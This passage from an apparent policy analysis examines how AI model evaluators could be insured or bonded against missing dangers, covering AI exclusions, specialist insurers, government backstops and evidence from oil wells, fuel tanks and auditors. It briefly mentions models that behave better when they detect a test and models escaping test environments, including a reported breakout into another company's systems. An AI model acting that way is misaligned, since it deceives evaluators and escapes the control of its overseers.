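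Evaluators could miss the same risk in several ways. Many may use the same published benchmark, and if its pathogen questions omit an important step, they will all miss the same danger. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so several evaluators may test the same one, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead them all. Evaluators also use AI to score answers. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a blind spot in one popular model could affect many evaluators' results.

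A court ruling could also lead to many claims at once. A first judgment that evaluators owe the public a duty of care would encourage lawsuits over old tests. Because indemnity policies are claims-made, lawsuits over tests from many years could fall on a single year's policies.

### Whose policies would pay

The $250 million figure is an unlikely worst case. If a model tested with a flawed benchmark hurt someone, the victims would have a case only against the evaluators that had tested that model. If five had done so, the insurer would owe $25 million. All fifty policies would pay in one year only if every evaluator had tested the same model or several models caused disasters. An insurer could also sell fewer policies, cap what it pays for one event across all of them, or pass some of the risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

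The same disaster would cost insurers far more under other policies than under the evaluators' policies. If a model carried out a cyberattack on 10,000 businesses, each with a $1 million cyber policy that paid in full, those policies would cost insurers $10 billion. The developer might have a few hundred million dollars of cover, since CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The five evaluators' policies would add $25 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the total.

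A missed catastrophic risk is the kind of event insurers fear most. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, thinks insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses." Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent coverage, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Refusing to insure evaluators would do almost nothing to reduce that exposure.

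Insurers may refuse simply because the market is too small. A few dozen evaluators paying $75,000 each would bring in perhaps $3 million a year, which hardly justifies hiring people who understand the work. It is cheaper to attach a standard AI exclusion to every policy, including the evaluators' policies.

Trout and colleagues sensibly recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the companies that supply AI models until insurers learn how to handle the correlation between those losses. For a business that uses a chatbot, this exclusion removes cover for one cause of loss among many. But a claim against an evaluator over a missed danger always involves a failure of the developer's model, so the same exclusion could remove the evaluator's most important cover.

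### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or additions to a policy, that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays for injuries and property damage caused by a business's ordinary operations. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

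None of Verisk's three forms applies to professional indemnity (E&O) insurance, but they could still leave an evaluator without cover. Many indemnity policies exclude deaths and physical damage, so an evaluator sued by a bereaved family might turn to its general liability policy. That policy may already exclude professional services, and the new endorsement could exclude claims involving AI as well.

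In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion that it calls "absolute", designed for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability policies. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an article by lawyers who advise policyholders, explains that the exclusion bars coverage for any claim stemming from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It also bars coverage for claims over statements about AI and over demands or legal requirements to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks, which is roughly what evaluators do.

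Berkley's definition of AI is broader than Verisk's. Jones Day's *A-Eye on Coverage* (2026) quotes it as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs." That would include ordinary prediction software as well as chatbots. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology.

It is unclear how far such wording has spread in E&O insurance. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. But most of the filings used Verisk's forms, which are for general liability. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports that some insurers are adding broad exclusions to professional indemnity policies, often without useful definitions.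 According to the summary of Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI by September 2026.

Filing an exclusion also doesn't mean that an insurer will use it. AIG has no current plans to use the one it filed. The law firm Ropes & Gray says insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use immediately, which lets them add it at a later renewal with little warning. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026), a Verisk vice president said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting its forms.

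More exclusions may follow, as Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting some for agentic AI (systems that act on their own). Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agentic exclusion in an E&O policy could remove cover for this sort of accident.

Insurers do not all agree with broad AI exclusions, and brokers, who earn money by arranging cover, have objected to them. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warns that such exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and notes that there had been very few claims so far. CSIS cites two leading scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect fears about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated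 or unwarranted."

### An AI exclusion in an evaluator's policy

An AI exclusion would leave an evaluator's policy in force. The evaluator would still owe the premium, and the insurer would still have to cover any claim outside the exclusion, but an evaluator would have very few such claims.

The words "arising out of" are broad. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that the insurer may not need to show that AI was the only cause of a loss, and the dispute may be over whether the connection was close enough. Berkley's wording is also not limited to the policyholder's own use of AI. If a stranger used a model to make a weapon, the insurer could refuse to cover the evaluator that had passed the model, even if the evaluator had tested it by hand. The exclusion would plainly apply to a model that escaped a test. The insurer could also say that a false alarm arose out of the development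 and deployment of AI, since the developer would be complaining about a delayed release. The insurer's argument would be weakest for a stolen laptop, if the theft had nothing to do with the laptop's contents.

The evaluator would have some good arguments against an AI exclusion. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and Policyholder Pulse explains that they often refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover the policy promises. This argument is strongest for companies whose main business is AI. If an evaluator's policy listed its services as "testing AI models" and then excluded every claim about AI, it would cover almost none of those services. The evaluator might also get its legal costs paid if a lawsuit combined excluded claims with others, such as a billing dispute, because an insurer usually has to defend the whole case if any part may be covered.

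I would not want an evaluator to depend on these arguments. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal in July 2026 knew of no leading case on how courts would read the new exclusions, and she expected E&O and directors' and officers' policies to produce some of the first disputes. An evaluator with $3 million could have to sue its insurer while defending itself against the victims. A court might also decide that a buyer with a professional broker should have understood what an "absolute" exclusion meant.

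An evaluator can fix the wording much more easily before buying the policy. Jones Day suggests asking insurers to delete phrases such as "arising out of" and to make exceptions for negligence, bodily injury and property damage. An evaluator might need only one added sentence, saying that the AI exclusion does not apply to claims over the professional services listed in the policy. A law that required evaluators to have insurance would need to require that sentence too, because otherwise an evaluator could comply by buying a policy that would never pay.

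### Specialist AI insurers

Some insurers now sell cover for AI instead of excluding it. Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers limits of up to $25 million for AI that performs badly, makes things up or breaks regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

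Either limit would be ample for the illustrative evaluator but small relative to a catastrophic loss. Armilla's maximum is 2.5 percent of a $1 billion loss, and AIUC's is 5 percent.

The larger difficulty is that most of these policies are for companies that build or use AI, while an evaluator's mistake is missing a danger in someone else's product. AXA XL, for example, covers some generative AI risks only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, and Testudo aims its policy at medium and large businesses that use generative AI.

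Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if an AI does worse than a target agreed with the customer, such as an error rate. An evaluator that used AI to scan transcripts for dangerous answers could, in principle, insure a promise to catch 95 percent of them. But measuring that rate requires knowing which answers are dangerous. The policy could not pay for a danger that nobody had thought to look for, which is how an evaluator is most likely to miss a catastrophic risk.

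Advertising is also a poor guide to what these policies cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counts a threat as covered if an insurer's public material names it, and treats the resulting total as an upper bound because the policy itself may be narrower.

AIUC may be the best placed to write a policy for evaluators. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, used to be chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). A specialist insurer seems able to offer a $5 million policy with a negotiated exception for testing work, especially if only a few evaluators bought one and the insurer could see which models each had tested. Lloyd's insurers might be harder to persuade. Ropes & Gray reports that they often decline to cover large language models because they consider the models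 too unpredictable to price.

### Paying for losses above the private limits

Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. For comparison, they estimate American losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Governments have helped cover nuclear accidents and terrorism, and several writers want them to do something similar for AI.

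Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price utilities could afford. Each operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute afterward to a second layer, and the federal government backs both layers. CSIS describes an AI version sketched by Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

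Nuclear power has far more plants to share the cost than AI has developers. If the pool had to pay $20 billion, a hundred reactors would owe $200 million each, but six AI developers would owe $3.3 billion each. A developer that had just passed $5 billion in revenue over three years could not easily pay that, so the government would probably have to pay more, and sooner. CSIS adds that reactors are in known places under one regulator, while a defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. CSIS would keep the three layers but wants Congress to wait for better data on AI incidents before setting them up.

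The terrorism programs are a worse fit. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to withdraw cover and some construction projects stopped. The American program pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism. An attack in which a group used a model to release a pathogen might qualify, but a model's accidental escape from its developer's control would not. Congress removed professional liability insurance and surety bonds from the program in 2005, so it would not help an evaluator's insurer in either case.

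Any AI insurance program would need its own definition of a qualifying event, and a vague one would lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they settled in January 2024. After an AI disaster, someone would have to decide whether a model had caused it or a criminal would have managed it anyway. Evaluators' records would be important evidence, but evaluators who had passed the model might not be neutral.

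Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but take some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. That money goes toward the losses. The bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, though investors would face the same problem of definition.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be $100 million.

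The government would get these estimates by surveying independent experts and the developers themselves. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout proposes paying respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If 40 percent say yes but respondents had predicted 25 percent, a yes earns a score of ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so an honest answer has the highest expected score if most other respondents are honest. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. The government could leave out a developer's own estimate when it set that developer's fee.

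Independent evaluators would be obvious people to ask, although those that depended on a developer for work would have their own conflict of interest. They would not need cover from the program, because Trout wants developers to be exclusively liable for these disasters.

Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover because the fees depended on a plant's maximum power and gave operators no reason to run it more safely. He recommends basing the fee for AI developers on computing power, which risks the same mistake. To avoid it, the survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards, and respondents would need reliable information about them.

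The fees would help pay for safety research, and Trout's program would match developers' own contributions, with a larger match for projects that more developers supported. Trout accepts that a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction. For that risk, the program could work only by making developers more careful beforehand.

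## Whether bonds and compulsory insurance make firms more careful

Compulsory insurance is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites a survey of the American legal system in which victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid, and the rest went to lawyers and others. He suggests that the best reason to require firms to be able to pay may be that it makes them behave better.

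Shavell compares two rules for people whose activity might harm others. An asset requirement bars anyone with too little money from the activity, while an insurance requirement lets them buy cover for the shortfall. If insurers can observe how careful their customers are, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement. If they can't, insurance makes customers less careful, and either rule may do more good.

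### The evaluator with $30 million at stake

In the earlier example, $400,000 of extra testing cut the chance of missing a $100 million danger from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but it was worth the cost only to an evaluator with at least about $26.7 million at stake. Suppose a law requires a $30 million policy and victims would win in court.

An insurer that could see how the evaluator tested would charge about $600,000 for the basic tests (2 percent of $30 million) and $150,000 for the careful ones. The $450,000 discount is only $50,000 more than the $400,000 cost of the extra tests. If an underwriter gave those tests credit for only three-quarters of their effect, the discount would fall to $337,500, which is less than they cost.

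The size of the policy matters as much as how well the insurer can tell whether an evaluator tests carefully. With a $5 million policy, which is closer to what a small evaluator might buy, even a perfectly informed insurer would offer a discount of only $75,000 for careful testing. Including the $3 million of its own money that the evaluator could lose, the total reward for careful testing is about $120,000, less than a third of its cost.

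An insurer that could not see the testing would expect everyone to do the cheap version, so it would have to charge everyone $600,000. The evaluator would then have $2.4 million left, and a $100 million award would take all of it. The extra tests would therefore be worth $36,000 to the evaluator (1.5 percent of $2.4 million), compared with $45,000 without insurance.

Shavell calls this the premium-related moral hazard, and one of his examples shows that even a small premium can cause it. Someone with $50 could cause $100 of harm, and spending $2.49 on care would cut the chance from 15 percent to 10 percent. Without insurance, care saves that person $2.50 on average, so it is just worthwhile. After paying a premium, the person has less than $50 to lose, so care is no longer worth $2.49 to them and they stop taking it.

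Ordinary moral hazard is worse. If the award fell within the $30 million limit, the evaluator would lose only its retention. With a retention of $100,000, the extra tests would save it $1,500 on average. The retention would have to be about $26.7 million to make the tests worthwhile, and an evaluator that could pay that much would hardly need the policy.

Insurance may improve evaluators' decisions about which jobs to take even if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. The evaluator without a biologist on its staff could profitably accept a pathogen test for anything above $60,000, but a $600,000 premium would make it reconsider. However, a careful evaluator would have to pay the same $600,000, four times the fair premium for its work, and might be the one to leave the market.

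If the evaluator held $30 million in capital, no one would need to check how carefully it tests, because it already knows and its own money would be at risk. The extra tests would again save it $450,000. But raising another $27 million at an assumed 8 percent a year would cost about $2.2 million, or 43 percent of the evaluator's income, before any interest it earned on the money. On each job, the extra tests would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm and cost $400,000, a net benefit to society of $1.1 million. The evaluator would therefore need to do at least two such jobs a year to justify the cost of the capital.

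Shavell's model assumes that people cannot add to their assets, which is roughly true of a small evaluator asked to find $27 million. In the model, an asset requirement makes nobody more careful and only excludes the people with the fewest assets. He expects the best requirement would be higher if firms could raise money, but still lower than the possible harm.

A surety bond changes an evaluator's incentives mainly by working like a capital requirement or like insurance. If the surety demands full collateral, the evaluator is putting up its own capital. If the surety takes no collateral but monitors the testing and sets its fee accordingly, it is acting as an insurer. A surety that did neither would leave the evaluator's incentive roughly unchanged, because the evaluator would lose its few assets to the surety instead of to the victims.

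| Requirement | What the extra tests save the evaluator | Yearly cost, apart from testing |
|---|---|---|
| None, with $3 million of its own | $45,000 | None |
| $30 million policy, insurer observes testing | At least $450,000 | $150,000 |
| $30 million policy, insurer cannot observe it | $1,500 to $36,000 | $600,000 |
| $30 million bond, no collateral or monitoring, 2 percent fee | $36,000 | $600,000 |
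| $30 million of its own capital | $450,000 | $2.2 million |

Shavell argues that financial requirements tend to do harm when the likely victims are a firm's own customers, who can allow for the risk when they decide what to buy. A developer hurt by an evaluator's false alarm is such a customer and can negotiate over that risk, but people hurt by a danger the evaluator missed are not. A requirement for evaluators is therefore better justified if it covers only harm to outsiders.

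An evaluator can also take care after making a mistake, by correcting it before it does more harm. Shavell's model deals with care that makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt it to care that reduces the harm, and find that it could be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity altogether. For example, an evaluator with $3 million has no financial reason to correct a mistake quickly, even if doing so would cut the damage from $100 million to $50 million, because either amount would ruin it.

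### Texas oil wells

A 2001 Texas law gave economists an unusually good test of a bonding rule. It required every oil and gas operator in the state to have financial backing to cover any damage it might leave behind. The rule took effect for each operator when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule applied to them.

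*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to follow 10,489 operators. The most visible effect was that more small operators left. Among operators already producing before 1997, 28.3 percent of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before (Boomhower, *Online Appendix*). The rate for the largest fifth barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 percent.

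Every environmental measure improved at the same time. Before the rule, departing operators left about 16 orphan wells a month, meaning unplugged wells with no owner to deal with them. Afterward they left about 3 a month. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter. Well blowouts fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison. The size of the drop in blowouts is uncertain because they are rare.

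The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, explains that the price of cover depended on an operator's safety history and ability to pay for environmental damage. Violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. The fall was partly due to better practices, but many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, so larger firms with better records took over much of the output.

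An industry can therefore become safer even if the firms that remain are not much more careful. This still protects groundwater, but only if the careless firms are the ones that leave. In Texas, the companies pricing the bonds could look up how often an operator had broken the rules. A surety has no such record for an AI evaluator and would mostly look at its finances. A donation-funded nonprofit would then look like a worse risk than a careless division of a rich consulting firm, and the rule might drive out the better tester.

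The Texas rule also improved behavior but did not raise enough to clean up the wells. In 2015, bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs (Pulitzer Center, 2021). In 11 of the 13 states examined in *Managing Environmental Liability*, the required bonds were too small to plug an average orphan well. On federal land, *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026) puts the average bond at $2,122 a well, about 3 percent of the $71,000 it costs to restore a site, and criticizes a proposal to return to minimums set in the 1950s and 1960s. A fixed sum for evaluators would probably go out of date faster, since each new generation of models can do more damage.

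Firms can also pass a liability to someone who will never pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied transfers of American oil and gas wells and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms. The transferred wells kept producing about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

A large evaluator could do something similar by giving its pathogen testing to a subcontractor with $3 million. Shavell's remedy is vicarious liability, which makes the hiring firm pay for the subcontractor's negligence. The hiring firm then has a reason to insist on careful work and, unlike a distant insurer, may know enough to recognize it.

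### Michigan fuel tanks

The evidence on insurance comes from gas stations. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds, financed mainly by fuel taxes, that met this requirement for owners. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new one.

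By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One insurer charged a yearly base price of $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old, and added 10 to 20 percent for a past leak.

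*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years and found that Michigan's switch cut their frequency by more than 20 percent relative to its neighbors. The switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

*Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, the researchers' later summary for the Cato Institute, draws on records of about 236,000 tanks. Yearly leaks per 100 facilities fell 61 percent in Michigan, from 6.51 to 2.56, and 46 percent in Illinois, from 5.23 to 2.82. The Illinois decline was mostly due to federal technical standards, which were removing old tanks nationwide. Michigan started from a higher rate and so had more room to improve, but it also had slightly older tanks, and officials there had expected thousands more claims.

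The insurers' prices explain much of the difference. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums at present value and cost about $3,000 more to buy. The evaluator weighing a $450,000 discount against $400,000 of testing faces a similar choice on a larger scale, but its gain is proportionally much smaller. Many owners also responded by closing leak-prone stations.

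The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it cannot show whether insured firms are more careful than uninsured ones. It does show that the way insurance is priced affects how careful firms are. A donor or government that covered every evaluator for the same low fee would be using the same approach as the fund that Michigan abandoned.

An insurance requirement may also be easier to enforce than other rules. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy, and that regulators lack the staff to check whether every firm is managing its tanks properly. Checking that a firm has insurance is much simpler. The same would be true of evaluators. A state official can read an insurance certificate without knowing how to test a model for weapons skills, but would then rely on the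 insurer to have that knowledge.

Tank owners may use surety bonds, letters of credit or trust funds instead of insurance. EPA (2014), a paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, notes that owners mainly use insurance or state funds. Evaluators offered the same choice would probably also prefer paying a premium to tying up their money.

### Auditors who shielded their own assets

Evaluators are more like financial auditors than gas stations, and some audit firms have made the opposite change, reducing what their partners could lose. Partners in accounting firms used to risk their homes and savings if the firm lost a large enough lawsuit. In Britain, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC all became limited liability partnerships (LLPs), which protect partners' personal assets. If having less to lose makes professionals careless, these firms' audits should have become worse.

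Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, found no evidence that audit quality, fees or market share fell after audit firms became limited liability partnerships (LLPs). Larger firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to switch, which fits Dye's prediction that the wealthiest auditors would protect themselves first. But after switching, firms took on a noticeably riskier mix of clients, with more publicly traded companies.

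This fits one half of Shavell's theory better than the other, since protection seems to have changed which jobs the auditors accepted more than how well they did them. An evaluator immune from suit might likewise test as carefully as before but agree to assess models it would once have refused. That could be welcome if it led competent evaluators to take on the most dangerous models, as supporters of a shield want.

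The finding is weaker support for a shield than it first appears. An accounting firm that becomes an LLP still risks the firm's own assets, while the FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed evaluator's assets too. The change also brought some extra scrutiny. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Another accountancy LLP* notes that PwC would have to publish full accounts for the first time. Finally, audit quality is hard to measure, and a study could miss a decline if most bad audits never come to light.

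### Leaks that show up and dangers that don't

That last problem is much worse for AI evaluation, which limits what the evidence from Texas and Michigan can prove about that field. At Michigan's early rate, 25,000 facilities would have about 1,600 leaks a year. Leaks were also hard to hide. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of the state's facilities each year, buyers tested the soil before a sale, and owners who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. Insurers could see both the condition of the tanks and the results.

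Insurers would have very few results from which to judge how careful an evaluator is. An evaluator that did five jobs a year, each with a 2 percent risk of a damaging miss, would have a 36 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A careful evaluator, with a 0.5 percent risk, would have a 78 percent chance. A clean ten-year record would therefore be only about twice as likely for the careful evaluator as for the careless one. In practice, most models would not contain a danger to miss, so insurers would learn even less from the record.

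Some misses would never come to light. A model might be able to help with a weapon without anyone ever seeking that help, or the developer might withdraw it first. Removing a fuel tank exposes an old leak, but nobody has to retest an AI model when its developer retires it. The FRONTIER Act's power to order a second assessment comes closest to such a requirement. If the Commerce Department used it on a random sample of evaluations, insurers could learn which evaluators missed things without waiting for a disaster.

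An evaluator's insurer may also bear a much smaller share of the loss. A typical leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and federal rules required cover of at least $1 million, so an insurer expected to pay nearly the whole bill and priced its policy accordingly. A $5 million policy would cover only 5 percent of a $100 million disaster, so the insurer would have correspondingly little reason to reward an evaluator for preventing it.

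Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on firms to prevent them. Help may be needed most there, but the best field evidence comes from modest, frequent accidents, and we can't tell from it whether insurers can also reduce harm from rare ones.

The fuel tank example carries over much better to models that escape their test environments. Victims notice the harm, the bills arrive soon, and an outsider can check the precautions. An insurer can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet about as easily as whether a fuel tank has two walls, and can charge less if the environment has no such route. It would do so only if its policy covered escapes.

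## Whether underwriters would improve evaluators' methods

A discount for careful testing works only if the underwriter can recognize careful testing. Michigan's insurers could look up a fuel tank's age and number of walls, but an evaluator's underwriter would have to judge whether specialists had tried hard enough to find a skill that a model might have. Scholars disagree about how good insurers are at learning such things and passing them on.

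### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some fields because they have better information. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that an insurer collects facts about each customer through application forms and site visits, compares them with the claims of many similar customers, and works out how much each precaution is worth. It then charges less to customers who take the precaution. A government rule applies to everybody, whereas a discount lets each customer decide whether the precaution is worth its cost. Insurers also give advice. Pollution underwriters, for example, send engineers to see how a landfill disposes of its waste.

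Competition is supposed to keep insurers looking for better precautions, because an insurer that finds a cheap one can require it, cut its premiums and win customers from its rivals.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt what they call the "regulation thesis," the idea that insurers make their customers safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) recounts one of their objections, that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival, which can charge them less because it didn't pay for the improvement. Trout describes the skeptics' main objection as moral hazard, meaning that customers take less care when insurance covers their losses. An insurer's inspections and deductibles would then mostly offset risk that the insurance itself had created.

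The evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery was also improving. But Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached those employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to make workplaces fairer.

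Much of the disagreement is about how careful evaluators would be without insurance. If an evaluator would test well anyway, insurance can only weaken its incentive to do so, and the insurer's inspections can at best restore its original level of care. If the evaluator would cut corners because it has only $3 million to lose, an insurer could get it to test more carefully than it would uninsured.

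### When insurers succeed

Trout's framework builds on this point. It first looks for distortions, which are reasons firms take too little care even when the law would make them pay for harm. These include having too few assets, competition that puts firms that spend on safety at a disadvantage, research that benefits rivals as much as the firm that paid for it, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence. Insurance can correct a firm's level of care only where at least one distortion exists.

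Trout applies the framework to developers, but it suits evaluators too. An evaluator that invents a better way to draw out a model's hidden skills will probably publish it, so its competitors benefit without funding the research. One botched evaluation could also discredit the whole field, but the evaluator responsible would bear only part of the damage. Overconfidence is probably less of a problem among evaluators than among developers, since many evaluators chose the work because they worry about AI.

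The framework's second step is to ask whether insurers will correct the distortions. Trout thinks this depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

| Factor | Insurers do most when | The illustrative evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | It is a large business with good records | Has $5 million of income and specialized work |
| Risk | Limits are large and liability is clear | Has a $5 million limit and claims that victims may lose |
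| Insurer | It is a specialist, or its customers own it | Would probably start with a general insurer |
| Market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Might find several insurers, or none |

Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. The evaluator's limit is a twentieth of that. If the premium is $75,000 and the insurer spends a tenth of it on examining the evaluator, the $7,500 would pay for less than four days of an expert's time at $2,000 a day, which is too little to repeat a $400,000 program of tests.

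The delay between a mistake and a claim also makes underwriters less able to improve evaluators' methods. Trout explains that insurers struggle with harms that appear years later, as asbestos disease did, because premiums then rise too late to change the behavior that caused the harm. Some researchers also suspect that underwriters underprice such policies and leave the losses to their successors. Claims-made policies shorten the insurer's exposure but do not help it learn sooner which evaluators were careless.

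### Law firms, reactors and cyberattacks

Of the well-studied professions, lawyers are the closest to evaluators. Both sell judgment, and a client may not discover a mistake for years. According to earlier writing reviewed in Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013), some lawyers' insurers look at how a firm chooses clients, checks for conflicts of interest and supervises its lawyers, and some offer seminars or telephone advice. But solo lawyers and very small firms have to accept standard terms, and their premiums are too small to pay for individual attention. Baker and Swedloff expect them to get a "cookie cutter" approach.

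By contrast, nearly half of the firms on two rankings of the biggest American law firms belong to mutual insurers, according to *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff, 2017). Members contribute capital and partners' time, and share information about their finances, strategy and malpractice claims with competing firms. Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* adds that many large firms want their insurers' advice and do not need to be pushed to take it.

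The largest of these mutuals, ALAS, hardly uses price as an incentive. In 2011 it charged a flat rate per lawyer that varied with the policy's limit and retention but not with the firm's risk. It relied instead on choosing its members carefully, and refused to renew 20 firms between 1992 and 2011. ALAS still promotes its strict admissions, and had a net worth of $1.36 billion in June 2026. A mutual for evaluators could work the same way. Expulsion would probably worry an evaluator more than a higher premium would, because developers would ask why it had lost its cover.

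It is harder to show that any of this made lawyers more careful. In a separate study of insurers' data, Baker and Swedloff found that both claims per 1,000 lawyers and the average loss per claim had declined at large firms since the early 1990s. They warn against generalizing from the data. Large firms were also hiring their own general counsel and building systems to detect conflicts of interest, so they might have improved without their insurers.

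Two of the other fields that Baker and Swedloff reviewed are less encouraging. Insurers do almost nothing to prevent gun violence because their policies exclude most of the claims it causes. An insurer that excludes claims over dangers evaluators miss would have as little reason to study how evaluators look for them. Medical malpractice insurers historically put more effort into limiting lawsuits than into protecting patients. So few injured patients sue that even a large improvement in safety hardly reduces claims, and one study estimated that hospitals bear only 22 percent of the cost of the injuries they cause. People harmed by a missed danger might sue evaluators even less often.

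Nuclear insurance is the best example of insurers learning a difficult technology. American Nuclear Insurers uses its plant inspections to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The inspectors were therefore measuring something that other experts also recognized.

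The insurers also estimated the danger more accurately than the government did, according to a 1992 study of actual events. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' rate means an accident every four years, compared with one every 200 years at the government's rate.

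Trout gives insurers part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed, because government inspectors and the industry's own safety body were working on the same plants. Inspecting a reactor is also easier to learn than judging an AI evaluation. Reactors last for decades, and a single insurer with a near monopoly can build up knowledge over many visits. Methods for testing AI may change so quickly that an underwriter has to relearn them within a year.

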